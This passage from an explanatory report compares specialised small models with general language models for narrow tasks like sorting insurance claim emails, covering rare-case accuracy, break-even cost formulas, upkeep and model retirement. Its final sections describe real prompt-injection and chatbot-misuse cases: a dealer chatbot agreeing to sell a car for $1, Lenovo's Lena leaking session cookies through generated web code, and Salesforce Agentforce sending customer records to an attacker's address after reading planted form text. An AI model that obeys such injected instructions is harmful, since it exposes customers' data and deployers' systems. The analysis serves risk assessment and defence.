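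Belcak and colleagues argue that an agent uses only a small part of what a general model can do. Long prompts confine the model to a few repeated operations, such as extracting a date or filling in a template, and fine-tuning could teach a small model to do the same. Other software reads the output, so the model has to produce one format reliably rather than handle many. An agent can also call different models for different steps, so its developer can keep a large model for the hard ones. Each call leaves a record of a prompt and an answer, and Belcak and colleagues suggest that 10,000 to 100,000 such records are enough to fine-tune a small replacement.

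"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates that specialised small models could reliably handle about 60% of the model calls in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company. The estimates are 40% for Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% for Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. The researchers looked at what each agent uses its model for and judged which uses were routine. They didn't replace any calls or measure any errors, so these figures are informed guesses about three open-source projects.

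The paper also presents two arguments for using larger models. First, they tend to understand language better than smaller models of the same generation, and this advantage might carry over to every language task, however narrow. Second, some research suggests that large models have a shared internal representation of meaning, which helps them transfer knowledge between languages and subjects. Belcak and colleagues reply that the studies behind the first argument leave out fine-tuning, designs made specifically for small models, and the option of letting a small model reason for longer. They consider the second argument irrelevant to most agents, because an agent's individual steps are too simple to need such abstract understanding.

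That last reply depends on the developer having divided the work well. If a step turns out to be harder than the developer expected, a small model may fail where a large one would have succeeded. Belcak and colleagues accept that large models are still better at planning, debugging and handling unexpected errors, at least at first. They also concede that it is unsettled whether small models are cheaper once a company has to run them itself.

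### Rare cases

In most workloads, a few kinds of case make up most of the volume, and many other kinds each turn up rarely. A specialised model may be trained on thousands of examples of the common cases and almost none of the rest.

*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) shows how similar overall results can hide a large difference on rare types of case. It compares two small models that sort reports of terrorist attacks into nine types. ConfliBERT was first trained on a large collection of writing about conflict, while Confli-mBERT was a general text model that Meher fine-tuned directly on the attack reports. Across all nine types, the total number of correct identifications differed by less than 1%. The models were almost equal on bombings, with F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.95. But on the three rarest types, which made up 1.7% of the test data, ConfliBERT scored 0.62 and Confli-mBERT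 0.30. ConfliBERT found 98 of the 154 hijackings, and Confli-mBERT found 40.

The training data contained 83,710 bombings but only 613 hijackings. Meher concludes that a model depends more on what it learned beforehand when labelled examples are scarce. This should help general models, whose broad training covers many unusual situations.

Meher's test of three mid-tier general models offers some support. Given no examples, the best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 66% of 2,000 attacks correctly, against 76% for Confli-mBERT. But when all nine attack types are weighted equally, Gemini's average F1 was slightly higher, at 0.60 against 0.58. Gemini scored only 0.07 on the type "Unknown", whose meaning depends on how the human coders used it. Without that type, Gemini's average is about 0.67, against 0.58 for Confli-mBERT. The sample probably contained only a few dozen of the rarest attacks,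 so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

Specialised models don't always fail on rare cases. ConfliBERT had the highest average of all the models, at 0.71. Christou and Tsoumakas's tuned models also kept their lead on the biographical and literary benchmarks when every relation counted equally, scoring 0.65 against GPT-5.4's 0.50.

Specialised models can also learn shortcuts that work on ordinary cases. In Huynh and Pham's data, 69% of the posts from the anxiety forum contained the word "anxiety" or a variant. When the researchers deleted the names of the conditions, a fine-tuned model with 3 billion weights lost 25 points, the most of any model they tested this way, while a frontier model lost about 9. Some loss is reasonable because the names are legitimate evidence, but the larger drop suggests that the fine-tuned model relied heavily on them. An insurer's classifier could similarly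 learn that "water" means water damage at home, and then misfile an email about a car caught in a flood.

Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 emails a month, of which 97% are ordinary and 3% are odd, such as a claim about a drone crashing through a greenhouse, a letter from a coroner, or a single message containing three claims. A specialist model labels 98% of the ordinary emails and 40% of the odd ones correctly, while a general model labels 96% and 80% correctly. These accuracy figures are invented, but the pattern resembles Meher's.

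| Model | Errors on 9,700 ordinary emails | Errors on 300 odd emails | All errors | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 194 | 180 | 374 | 96.3% |
| General model | 388 | 60 | 448 | 95.5% |

The specialist is more accurate overall, even though it misfiles three times as many odd emails as the general model. With this mix of emails, a gain of one percentage point on ordinary emails outweighs a loss of 32 points on odd ones. The general model is still the better choice if an error on an odd email does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as an error on an ordinary one.

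Ordinary testing could easily miss the problem. A random sample of 200 emails would contain about six odd ones, too few to tell 40% accuracy from 80% with any confidence. The insurer would need to collect odd emails deliberately and score them separately.

It could also let the specialist handle the emails it is confident about and send the rest to a general model or a person. This works only if low confidence is a reliable sign of a likely mistake. Šuppa and Kopčan tested this with Jev on six test sets where it was less accurate than the published method. On three, Jev usually matched the published accuracy by answering only when it was confident, while still answering 41–87% of the questions. On the other three, no confidence threshold brought Jev up to the published accuracy.

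### Where specialists lead, and where general models have caught up

Specialised models have their clearest advantage when the labels come from a large private or technical classification system. Jev fell short on all five test sets with more than 300 possible labels. One required matching descriptions of cyberattacks to a catalogue of 737 techniques. Jev's first choice was right 44% of the time, compared with 77% for a model trained on labelled examples. The insurer's twelve categories are much easier, unless their meanings depend heavily on the insurer's own rules.

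Specialised models also remain strong in weather forecasting. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. These comparisons are with other forecasting systems, so they don't measure its lead over a general language model.

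General models have caught up with specialised ones on many simple judgements with plain labels. Jev matched or beat the published method on five of six test sets that required a choice between two answers, such as whether a statement was true or false.

General models have also begun to do work that used to require specialised scientific models. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general models could design new proteins using reasoning and code. Laboratory tests gave evidence that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs attached to all five intended targets, and about 11% of the designs succeeded, according to UA.News (2026). Specialised biology models still helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test.

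## When does a task-specific model pay for itself?

A task-specific model usually costs more to set up than a general model and less to run, so it pays for itself only if it handles enough requests. For short texts such as claim emails, that can mean hundreds of thousands of requests a month. The threshold is much lower when each request is long, or when the task-specific model avoids expensive mistakes. It rises as general models get cheaper, and their prices have been falling quickly.

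### The break-even volume

Suppose the insurer receives *q* emails a month. With a general model, it pays *c_g* for each request. The model mislabels a share *e_g* of the emails, and each mistake costs *L* on average, mostly in the time it takes staff to notice the email and redirect it. The monthly cost is

$$C_g = q\,(c_g + e_g L)$$

A specialised model has its own cost per request, *c_s*, and its own error rate, *e_s*. The insurer also pays *F* to build the model, which it can spread over the *T* months that the model stays in service, and *M* a month for upkeep:

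$$C_s = \frac{F}{T} + M + q\,(c_s + e_s L)$$

Setting the two costs equal and writing Δ*e* for the specialised model's extra error rate, *e_s* − *e_g*, gives the break-even volume:

$$q^* = \frac{F/T + M}{c_g - c_s - \Delta e\,L}$$

Above this volume, the specialised model is cheaper. If the denominator is zero or negative, the specialised model saves nothing on each request, so it isn't cheaper at any volume.

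Here is the insurer's case with illustrative figures. Building the model costs $60,000, it stays in service for 24 months, and upkeep costs $3,000 a month. A request costs 1 cent with the general model and a tenth of a cent with the specialised one, and the two are equally accurate. Then

$$q^* = \frac{60{,}000/24 + 3{,}000}{0.01 - 0.001} = \frac{5{,}500}{0.009} \approx 611{,}000$$

The insurer in the earlier example receives 10,000 emails a month. It would spend $5,500 a month on the specialised model to save $90 on requests.

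The price of 1 cent is realistic for a frontier model. Marshall reports that Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so a request with 1,000 input tokens and a 50-token reply costs exactly 1 cent. The other figures are invented, and the result is sensitive to some of them.

The break-even volume is especially sensitive to errors. If a mistake costs $1, a specialised model that makes mistakes on an extra 0.9% of emails loses its whole price advantage. In the previous section's invented example, the specialised model made fewer errors overall but more on odd emails. If every mistake costs $5, its greater accuracy saves 3.7 cents per email, and the break-even volume falls to about 120,000. But if a mistake on an odd email costs $50 and one on an ordinary email still costs $5, the specialised model's errors cost about 50 cents more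 per email than the general model's, which is more than fifty times what it saves on the request. A deployer that compares only the two models' prices may therefore miss a much larger difference in the cost of their errors.

Economists find the same pattern of fixed costs in other uses of AI. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, an account of a workshop on the economics of automation, gives the example of a bank that has to fine-tune a model on its private data before a chatbot can replace its customer service staff. If few customers use the chatbot, the bank may not recover the cost. At the same workshop, Flavio Calvino and Luca Fontanelli presented research finding that French firms that develop their own AI tend to be larger and newer than those that buy it. Given the formula, we would expect the difference in size, because large firms have more requests and can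 share one team among several specialised models. If sharing halved the insurer's building and upkeep costs for each model, the break-even volume would halve too.

### What happens when general models get cheaper

The calculation so far assumes that prices stay constant for two years, which is unrealistic. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated how quickly the lowest cost of reaching a given score has fallen on five benchmarks. On average, it fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for instance, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

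If the insurer's general model became cheaper at this rate, a request that cost 1 cent at the start would cost about 0.08 cents after a year and 0.006 cents after two. The average over the 24 months would be

$$\bar{c}_g = \frac{0.01}{24}\int_0^{24} 13^{-t/12}\,dt = 0.01 \times \frac{1 - 13^{-2}}{2\ln 13} \approx 0.0019$$

If the specialised model still costs 0.1 cents per request, the average saving per request shrinks from 0.9 cents to less than 0.1 cents, and the break-even volume rises to about 5.9 million requests a month. After 11 months, the general model would be cheaper even before counting upkeep.

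This overstates the effect, mainly because a deployer doesn't get the price fall automatically. Epoch AI's figure tracks the cheapest model at each date, but developers of closed models seldom cut the price of an existing model in 2025. To get the whole fall, the insurer would have to keep switching to new models. If it switched only once, after a year, the break-even volume would be about 1.3 million. Switching also costs money. If it cost $12,000, the general model's advantage would shrink, and the break-even volume would be about 1.1 million.

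Better chips, more efficient software and stronger small models to start from make specialised models cheaper too. But if both prices fell 13-fold a year, the break-even volume would still be 3.2 million, because the gap between the prices would also shrink. Building and upkeep costs would fall more slowly, because they are largely wages.

| What happens over the 24 months | Average saving per request | Break-even requests a month |
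|---|---|---|
| Neither price changes | 0.90 cents | 611,000 |
| The general model's price falls 13-fold a year | 0.09 cents | 5.9 million |
| The general model's price falls 4.7-fold a year | 0.21 cents | 2.6 million |
| Both prices fall 13-fold a year | 0.17 cents | 3.2 million |
| The insurer moves to a general model at a thirteenth of the price, once, after a year | 0.44 cents | 1.3 million |

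The third row reflects a slowdown that Roodman and Bye found. The cost of a new level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, but after two years it falls only 4.7-fold a year. Sorting emails into twelve categories is not a new ability for AI models, so the slower rate is probably the better guide for the insurer.

A sensible insurer would also switch back to a general model as soon as the monthly saving from the specialised one fell below the cost of upkeep. The break-even volume would then be 2.8 million rather than 5.9 million, even at the 13-fold rate. At that volume, the insurer would use the specialised model for only about seven months.

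Estimates of how fast prices are falling vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier estimates for particular benchmarks and performance levels that run from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold. Epoch AI's estimate uses five benchmarks. Its full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), describes them as covering mathematics, science and games of skill, none of which resembles sorting emails. The direction of the change is much more certain than its size. A deployer that assumes constant prices will overestimate what a specialised model saves, perhaps by a factor of two, or perhaps by much more.

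### Which general model, and how many tokens?

The price of a general request depends mostly on which general model the deployer would otherwise use. *Cost-Optimal Foundation Model Deployment Portfolio for Transportation Management* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens in January 2026. At those prices, the insurer's request costs an eighth of a cent, and the break-even volume rises from 611,000 to 22 million requests a month. Even if the specialised model cost nothing to run, it would need 4.4 million a month to recover the cost of building and upkeep.

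The insurer can get about 97% of the saving by moving from a frontier model to a mid-tier one, without building anything. For short, routine requests, this is usually the strongest financial argument against specialising, and a likely reason the companies that cut their AI costs in 2026 mostly moved from one general model to another.

Discounts for repeated text can lower the general model's price further. Every request includes the same descriptions of the twelve categories, and some developers charge less for text that their computers have recently processed, which is called prompt caching. If 800 of the 1,000 input tokens repeat and the developer charges a tenth of the normal price for them, a request to Fable 5.2 would cost 0.42 cents instead of 1 cent, and the break-even volume would be 1.7 million. The method in Anthropic's guide to sorting insurance tickets would save less, because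 it adds a different set of similar tickets to each prompt.

A general model costs much more to use when it reasons before answering or runs as an agent. If Fable 5.2 writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it gives a label, the request costs 5 cents, and the break-even volume falls to about 112,000. Agents can use far more tokens, because they call a model repeatedly and often send it the accumulated record of their work each time. *The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of running frontier models has been rising 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. A deployer that always uses the newest model can therefore pay more per request even while the price of any fixed level of performance falls.

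Long inputs have the same effect. In *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models*, Platt and Nayak (2025) fine-tuned an open model with 7 billion weights to answer questions about ship movements. Each question came with the positions of hundreds of vessels, so the average input was about 74,000 tokens. They estimated that at around 10,000 questions a day, the tuned model would cost $8,400 a year to run, compared with $2.19 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

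The larger figure looks too high. At the GPT-4o price that Cheng and colleagues list, $2.50 per million input tokens, questions of that length would cost roughly $0.7 million a year. The saving is still large, at about 19 cents a question. Given the insurer's building and upkeep costs, a specialised model would break even at about 29,000 questions a month, a tenth of this project's volume. But it might be less accurate. The tuned model answered 75 of 100 hand-checked questions correctly, and Platt and Nayak compared its cost with GPT-4o's but not its accuracy.

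### The cost of idle hardware

The formula treats *c_s* as a fixed price per request, which is accurate if the insurer's specialised model runs on a service that charges by the token. Cheng and colleagues list hosted open models that a deployer can fine-tune, including Llama 3.1 8B at $0.18 per million tokens. At that price, the insurer's request would cost about 0.02 cents.

The formula is less accurate if the insurer rents or buys its own graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models. A rented GPU costs the same whether or not it is busy. At an illustrative 50 cents an hour, it would cost $360 a month. That is about 0.06 cents per email for 611,000 emails, but 3.6 cents per email for 10,000, which is more than a frontier model costs. These figures don't include paying someone to maintain the machine.

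Cheng and colleagues worked through a similar problem for an imaginary traffic management centre with five jobs, such as watching road cameras and drafting incident reports. They calculated how many requests an hour would justify buying a $1,600 GPU and using it for three years. For text, the centre would need 617 requests an hour, day and night, if the GPU replaced the inexpensive general model GPT-4o-mini, or 2,684 if it replaced a hosted copy of Llama 3.1 8B. The busiest of the four text jobs had 120 requests an hour. These thresholds cover only buying the hardware, so adding electricity and staff would raise them.

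For the camera job, which processed 200 images an hour, whether owning a GPU would pay for itself depends on the alternative. It would do so above 8 images an hour if the centre would otherwise use GPT-4o, but only above 309 if it would otherwise use a cheap open vision model through an API. The centre's cheapest acceptable plan cost $34 a month and needed no GPU. It used hosted open models for four jobs and GPT-4o-mini for incident reports, the only job where no open model met the quality standard. The volumes and quality scores are invented, but the prices were real in January 2026.

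Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) give a more favourable estimate for local hardware in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*. They found that a small open model on a $2,000 GPU would pay for itself within about three months compared with leading commercial models. Medium-sized models took between 2 and 34 months, and the largest took up to 69 months. They recommend small models even to companies that process fewer than 10 million tokens a month.

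That recommendation conflicts with Pan and colleagues' own calculation, which assumes the GPU runs at full capacity throughout business hours. For Qwen3-30B, one of the small models, this means 114 million tokens a month. They also assume two output tokens for every input token, and output tokens cost more. At the paper's prices, only 10 million tokens a month in the same mix would cost about $71 on GPT-5, so the GPU would take more than two years to pay for itself.

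The insurer's 10,000 emails also come to about 10 million tokens a month, but nearly all are input. At the same prices they would cost less than $20 a month, so the GPU would take over nine years to pay for itself. The calculation also leaves out staff and maintenance, which Pan and colleagues list as future work.

### What it costs to build a specialised model

Labelled examples are often a smaller part of the cost of building a task-specific model than deployers expect. *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) tested eight language models on eight classification tasks to find out how many examples a small tuned model needs to match a large general one. The average was about 100, but the number varied widely by task and was significantly higher for tasks with only two categories. It is probably higher now, because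 general models have improved since 2024. Still, a clerk who spends two minutes on each email could label 500 in about 17 hours.

Evaluation can take more labels than training. To measure an accuracy of about 95% to within one percentage point, the insurer would need roughly 1,800 labelled emails not used in training, and more if it wanted to measure rare categories separately. But it needs the same test to judge a general model properly, so *F* should leave out this cost and include only what the specialised model adds. In practice, a deployer can start using a general model without collecting any test emails, which makes the general model look cheaper than it is.

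Computing power is a minor expense when fine-tuning a small model. Platt and Nayak trained theirs in 12 hours on a single data-centre GPU, using 21,543 questions and answers written by two OpenAI models. Most of the $60,000 in the insurer's example would pay engineers to prepare the data, try different base models and connect the result to the insurer's software. The first attempts may fail. Platt and Nayak tried two other open models first, and found that one memorised patterns without understanding them and the other gave made-up positions for ships.

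Marshall's account of PayPal's experience suggests that this expertise can be the deciding cost. During internal tests, the company moved an AI shopping assistant to a smaller, faster model and then fine-tuned it. Accuracy improved, but not enough. PayPal later decided to do less fine-tuning, partly because it takes a specialist team.

### Upkeep

A specialised model reflects the emails the insurer trained it on, and those go out of date. The insurer may start selling pet insurance, a flood may bring in hundreds of claims of a once-rare kind, or a new web form may change the layout of every message. Platt and Nayak advise retraining their ship model once a year, because shipping routes, regulations and technology change. The insurer also has to notice when its model gets less accurate, so someone has to keep checking a sample of labels by hand.

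Engineers recognised this problem long before general language models were sold through APIs. In 2015, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google compared it to debt in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They pointed out that machine learning code is only a small part of a working system, and that the much larger body of software that collects data, checks it and monitors the results also needs maintenance. They also warned that "changing anything changes everything", because a model learns from its inputs in combination. If the insurer's web form stops asking for a policy number, the model may give more weight to other features of the email, and its errors may shift to categories nobody was monitoring.

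Staff turnover makes this worse. The engineer who built the sorter knows why letters from solicitors count as complaints and which old emails had unreliable labels. If that engineer leaves without writing it down, whoever retrains the model next could have to work it out again. A software company that sells a claims tool to many insurers can keep a team to maintain it, while a single insurer with one small model may not be able to.

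These costs greatly affect the break-even volume because the insurer pays them every month. If upkeep costs $6,000 a month instead of $3,000, that volume rises from 611,000 to 944,000.

### When the base model disappears

A fine-tuned model also depends on the organisation that runs the base model it was fine-tuned from. Insurers that had fine-tuned a model through OpenAI faced this dependence in 2026, when the company began closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives the schedule. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never used the service. From July 2, it also turned away organisations that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027.

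Tuned models that already exist will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. It shut down tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano on October 23, 2026, six months after announcing the date. GPT-4.1 nano dated from April 2025, so a customer that fine-tuned it immediately could use the result for about 18 months. OpenAI suggests GPT-5.4 nano as the new base model, but the old fine-tuning doesn't transfer to it. From January 6, customers won't be able to repeat the work through OpenAI's service.

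Eighteen months is a fairly typical lifespan for a commercial model. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) reports 22 model retirements by three providers. The median time from release to retirement was 16.4 months, and 17 of the 22 models lasted less than 24. The sample is small and doesn't include models still in service. If the insurer's specialised model lasted 16.4 months instead of the assumed 24, the break-even volume would rise to about 740,000.

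The insurer can avoid this risk by fine-tuning an open-weight model, since it can keep a copy of the weights and run them for as long as it likes. Many fine-tuning tools are independent of any one developer. In an article on fine-tuned models, the research and advisory firm Forrester names Axolotl, Unsloth and Together AI, and argues that better open models and tools are making specialisation practical for more companies. Its examples include TravelersLLM, which the American insurer Travelers built to support underwriting analysis and research, and Thomson, which Thomson Reuters trained on legal, tax and regulatory material.

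These are large companies with valuable private data, and most of their models cover a field rather than a single task. Forrester describes the release of such models as "still a relative trickle" in most enterprises. It also reports that Databricks stopped work on its general model, DBRX, because costs remained too high, and that ServiceNow stopped updating its own model and supports other companies' models instead. Companies can therefore still specialise models after OpenAI's closure, but they have lost a convenient way to do it. The insurer that used to upload a file of labelled emails to OpenAI now has to choose a base model, a training tool and a host, which makes its model more expensive to build and maintain.

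### General models need upkeep too

A deployer that uses a general model through an API has no control over how long the model stays available. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three for specialised variants, such as chat or programming models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks' notice. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5, released in August 2025, and its smaller versions from the API on December 11, 2026.

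The services around a model can close as well. OpenAI scheduled two to shut down on November 30, 2026, one that stored customers' reusable prompts and one that ran their tests. An insurer that used both would have had to move its prompt and its test emails elsewhere even if it was happy with the model.

A replacement model may not make the same decisions as the old one. Groq, a company that hosts open models, recommended GPT-OSS 120B as a replacement for Llama 3.3 70B. Ku and Siddiqui compared the two on 50 cases that each required a decision to approve or decline. The models disagreed on 19 cases, and the number of approvals fell from 23 to 6. When the same model handled the same case three times, its decision rarely varied, so chance explains little of this difference. The settings may explain some of it, because the newer model had a higher limit on the length of its answers and an instruction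 to reason briefly. The comparison doesn't show which model was right, but a sudden change in how many claims a system approves would be a serious problem for an insurer either way.

In the VentureBeat survey described earlier, 70% of respondents whose companies had replaced a model said it took weeks of extra engineering. For 55%, the new model performed at least as well as the old one. The other 45% either had to rework the application because performance dropped or went back to the original model. The survey didn't cover which parts of the application needed the work, but Marshall notes that engineers tailor prompts, tools and tests to a particular model. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of the software company Box, told VentureBeat that executives often wrongly assume a newer model will give better results.

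Reluctance to do this work may explain a pattern in the OpenRouter data. MIT FutureTech reports that older models often keep their users when newer ones appear, even though OpenRouter makes switching very easy. This surprised the workshop's participants, who suggested that experiments may be expensive or that users may have built their applications around a particular model. They also considered a simpler explanation, that the models are good at different things.

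*M* in the break-even formula should therefore be the difference between the two models' upkeep costs. If the general model needs $1,000 of work a month, averaged over quiet periods and replacements, the specialised model's net upkeep falls to $2,000 and the break-even volume to 500,000. The difference could even favour the specialised model if the task is very stable. An insurer with its own copy of a tuned open model, for example, never has to replace it on a developer's schedule. A company that fine-tunes each new model as it comes out has the costs of both approaches. Marshall reports that Ren Zhang, PayPal's head of AI product, gave the need to fine-tune each new model as another reason for doing less fine-tuning.

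Some companies find specialised models worthwhile for part of their work. Marshall reports that Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, uses smaller tuned models for repeated, well-defined tasks, such as matching freelancers to projects, and larger models for open-ended work. This fits the formula well, because repeated tasks provide the volume and well-defined ones keep the models' upkeep low.

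### When the task may change

Adding a thirteenth category to the insurer's general model takes a few sentences in the prompt and a new round of tests. With a specialised model, staff also have to collect and label examples of the new category, and perhaps relabel old emails that now belong in it, before an engineer retrains the model. If this extra work costs $12,000 and happens once a year, it adds $1,000 a month to the upkeep and raises the break-even volume to about 722,000.

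Larger changes can make the specialised model useless. The insurer might want the software to draft replies as well as sort emails, or it might reorganise its claims department and abandon the twelve categories. Most of the money spent on building the specialised model would then be lost. A general model can usually take on the new task, so some of its excess capability protects the deployer against changes in its needs.

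This can make waiting worthwhile even when the volume is well above break-even. Suppose a larger insurer receives a million emails a month. With the illustrative figures, a specialised model saves it $6,000 a month after upkeep. Over 24 months it saves $144,000, which leaves $84,000 after the $60,000 build cost. But if there is a 50% chance that a reorganisation will make the model useless after three months, the insurer might save only $18,000, for a net loss of $42,000. The average of the two outcomes is a gain of $21,000.

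Suppose the insurer instead uses a general model for three months and builds the specialised one only if the categories are still in use. In the good case, it gives up $18,000 of savings and gains $66,000 instead of $84,000. In the bad case, it doesn't build the specialised model, so it loses nothing. The average gain is $33,000, so waiting is the better choice.

The three months are useful because each label that a handler corrects becomes a training example. Belcak and colleagues suggest that companies use an agent's records in this way to train its smaller replacement. Prices might also fall enough during that time that the specialised model is no longer worth building. A tax on general models or a subsidy for specialised ones would change these sums, but there would still be an advantage in waiting for a task to settle down. A replacement takes weeks of engineering, which is a strong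 reason to keep putting off the decision, so the insurer should set a date for it when it launches the general model.

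## What risks come from capability the task does not need?

The break-even formula covers mistakes a model makes on its own task but leaves out harm from abilities the task doesn't require. The size of that harm depends largely on who can use those abilities and what the deployer has connected the model to. An email sorter that can only return one of twelve labels adds very little risk of this kind, even if it runs on a frontier model. A public chatbot adds more, and an agent with access to customer files, payments or the internet can add far more.

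### A formula for the risk

The expected harm from one deployment over a year is roughly

$$R = \sum_{k}\sum_{r} a_{kr}\, f_{kr}\, d_{kr}$$

Here *k* is a harmful capability, such as finding security holes or writing fraudulent letters, and *r* is the route by which it might be used. A user may ask for it, hostile text in the input may trigger it, or the model may use it unprompted while working on its task. The term *a* is the chance that this happens during the year, *f* is the chance that the safeguards (including the model's trained refusals, any filters and any human checks) then fail, and *d* is the damage that follows. The risk from excess capability is the part of the sum that covers capabilities the task doesn't need.

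Suppose there is a 50% chance each year that someone sends the insurer an email with hidden instructions for its model, and a 10% chance that the model follows them. If the model can only sort emails, the worst result is a misfiled claim that costs $2,000 to fix, so the expected loss is $100 a year. If it can also approve payments, a successful attack might cost $500,000, which raises the expected loss to $25,000 a year. These figures are invented, but they show how an added permission can multiply the risk even when the model's abilities stay the same.

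A stronger model may detect more attacks, which lowers *f*, but it may also do more damage when an attack succeeds, which raises *d*. A deployer therefore can't assume that switching to a weaker model reduces the risk.

The sum also needs a term for combinations of abilities. An agent that can find a flaw in a website, write code to exploit it and keep trying after each failure is more dangerous than separate ratings of those abilities would suggest. Nobody has reliable numbers for most of these terms, so the formula is mainly useful for working out which term a given safeguard would change.

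### Users who take a chatbot off its task

The best-known cases date from December 2023 and January 2024. In December, visitors to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, discovered that its chatbot ran on ChatGPT. One visitor got it to write a computer program. Another, Chris Bakke, instructed it to agree with anything a customer said, and it accepted his offer of $1 for a new Chevrolet Tahoe. In January, BBC News reported that Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the delivery company DPD, had got its chatbot to swear and to write a poem criticising the company. DPD blamed a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot.

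Only some of this involved excess capability. A car dealer's chatbot doesn't need to write programs, and a parcel company's doesn't need to write poems. But the dealer's chatbot does need to discuss cars and prices, so when it accepted $1 for a car, it was doing its own job badly. A less general model might have made the same mistake. Both companies were somewhat embarrassed but suffered little other harm.

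In a more serious case from August 2025, the news site Cybernews reported that its researchers could use a single message of about 400 characters to make Lena, a customer support chatbot run by the computer maker Lenovo, expose the session cookies of support staff. A session cookie is a piece of data that keeps someone logged in, so a thief who copies it may be able to enter the same account. The researchers began the message with an ordinary product question, then asked for the answer as web page code that would send the cookie elsewhere. They warned Lenovo before publishing, and the company fixed the flaw.

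The attack relied on Lena's ability to write web page code, which answering product questions seldom requires. It also relied on Lenovo's software, which ran the code in a support agent's browser without checking it. Lenovo could have prevented the theft by using a less capable model or by displaying every answer as plain text. The second remedy is cheaper and works with any model.

A strong objection to worrying about users at all is that almost anyone who can open a shop's chatbot can also open ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which will write a program or a poem without any trickery. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made this kind of argument about open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, arguing that the focus should be on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing technology. By that standard, *d* in the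 formula should include only damage that would not have happened without the deployment, which is close to zero for most of what people might ask a shop's chatbot to do.

The objection is weaker when the chatbot gives someone access they couldn't easily get elsewhere. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify their identity with a government-issued document before using some of its most advanced models through its API. A retailer passes this check once, but visitors to its website may not have to log in, so someone OpenAI would turn away could reach the same model through the retailer's chatbot.

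Monitoring can also be weaker. A developer that notices abuse in its own chat app can ban the account. When requests come through a retailer, the developer sees one large customer, unless the retailer labels each request with a user identifier. The retailer might never read its own records. If the retailer runs an open model on its own servers, no outside company sees the requests.

Some people want to use models in someone else's name. Microsoft alleged in a lawsuit it publicised in 2025 that a group it calls Storm-2139 had used stolen customer credentials to reach AI models on its cloud service, got around their safeguards and sold the access to others. The buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The case shows that there is a market for such access, but because the group used stolen credentials, it doesn't show that shops' chatbots supply that market.

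The marginal-risk objection fails for the deployer's own data. ChatGPT can't look up a stranger's insurance policy, but the insurer's chatbot may be able to. If a user persuades it to reveal another customer's address, the deployment has made that harm possible. Most of this risk comes from the chatbot's permissions, and a fairly weak model with the same access could leak the same address.

Users have almost no way to misuse the insurer's email sorter. The people who write to the insurer have no chat window and never see the model's output, so they can't get a program or a poem out of it, though they can still try to influence the label it gives their email.

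### Hostile text in the input

A language model receives its instructions and the material it has to process as a single stream of text, and it can't always tell which parts carry the deployer's authority. An attacker can exploit this by putting instructions in the material, which the model may follow. The programmer Simon Willison named this attack prompt injection in 2022. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake et al., 2023) showed that the attacker doesn't need direct access to the model, because the instructions can sit in a web page or an email until a model reads it for someone else.

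Many narrow tasks consist of reading what strangers send, such as claim emails, invoices, job applications and support tickets. These tasks can give an attacker a regular way to reach the model, even if they look too dull to need much security. How much the attacker can achieve depends on what the model can do and what the deployer lets it do.

| What the insurer lets its model do | What a successful injection could achieve | Abilities the attacker needs the model to have |
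|---|---|---|
| Return one of twelve labels | Send a claim to the wrong team | Reading |
| Draft replies for staff to send | Put a false promise or a fraudulent link into a reply | Writing |
| Search customer files and send email | Send customers' details to the attacker | Searching, selecting and summarising |
| Run programs and use the internet | Attack the insurer's systems or someone else's | Programming and finding security flaws |

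Each risk in the table requires both a permission and an ability. A frontier model that can only return a label can't attack anyone's systems, however much it knows about security, and neither can a small classifier with full internet access, because it can't write a program. Risk rises fastest when a deployer gives a very capable model wide permissions, the same combination that makes an agent useful.

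In 2025, Willison called one especially dangerous set of permissions the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted people, and a way to send information out. A model with all three can leak private data to anyone who can get it to read their text.

Salesforce's Agentforce, a product for building business agents, had this combination. In September 2025 the security company Noma reported that an attacker could put instructions into the description box of a web form that businesses use to collect sales enquiries. If an employee later asked the agent to deal with the enquiry, a request about as routine as sorting a claim email, the agent could follow those instructions, collect customer records and send them to an outside web address. Salesforce's software still trusted that address after the address's registration had lapsed, and Noma bought it for $5. Noma demonstrated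 the attack itself and didn't report any theft by criminals. Salesforce has since tightened its controls on where agents can send data.

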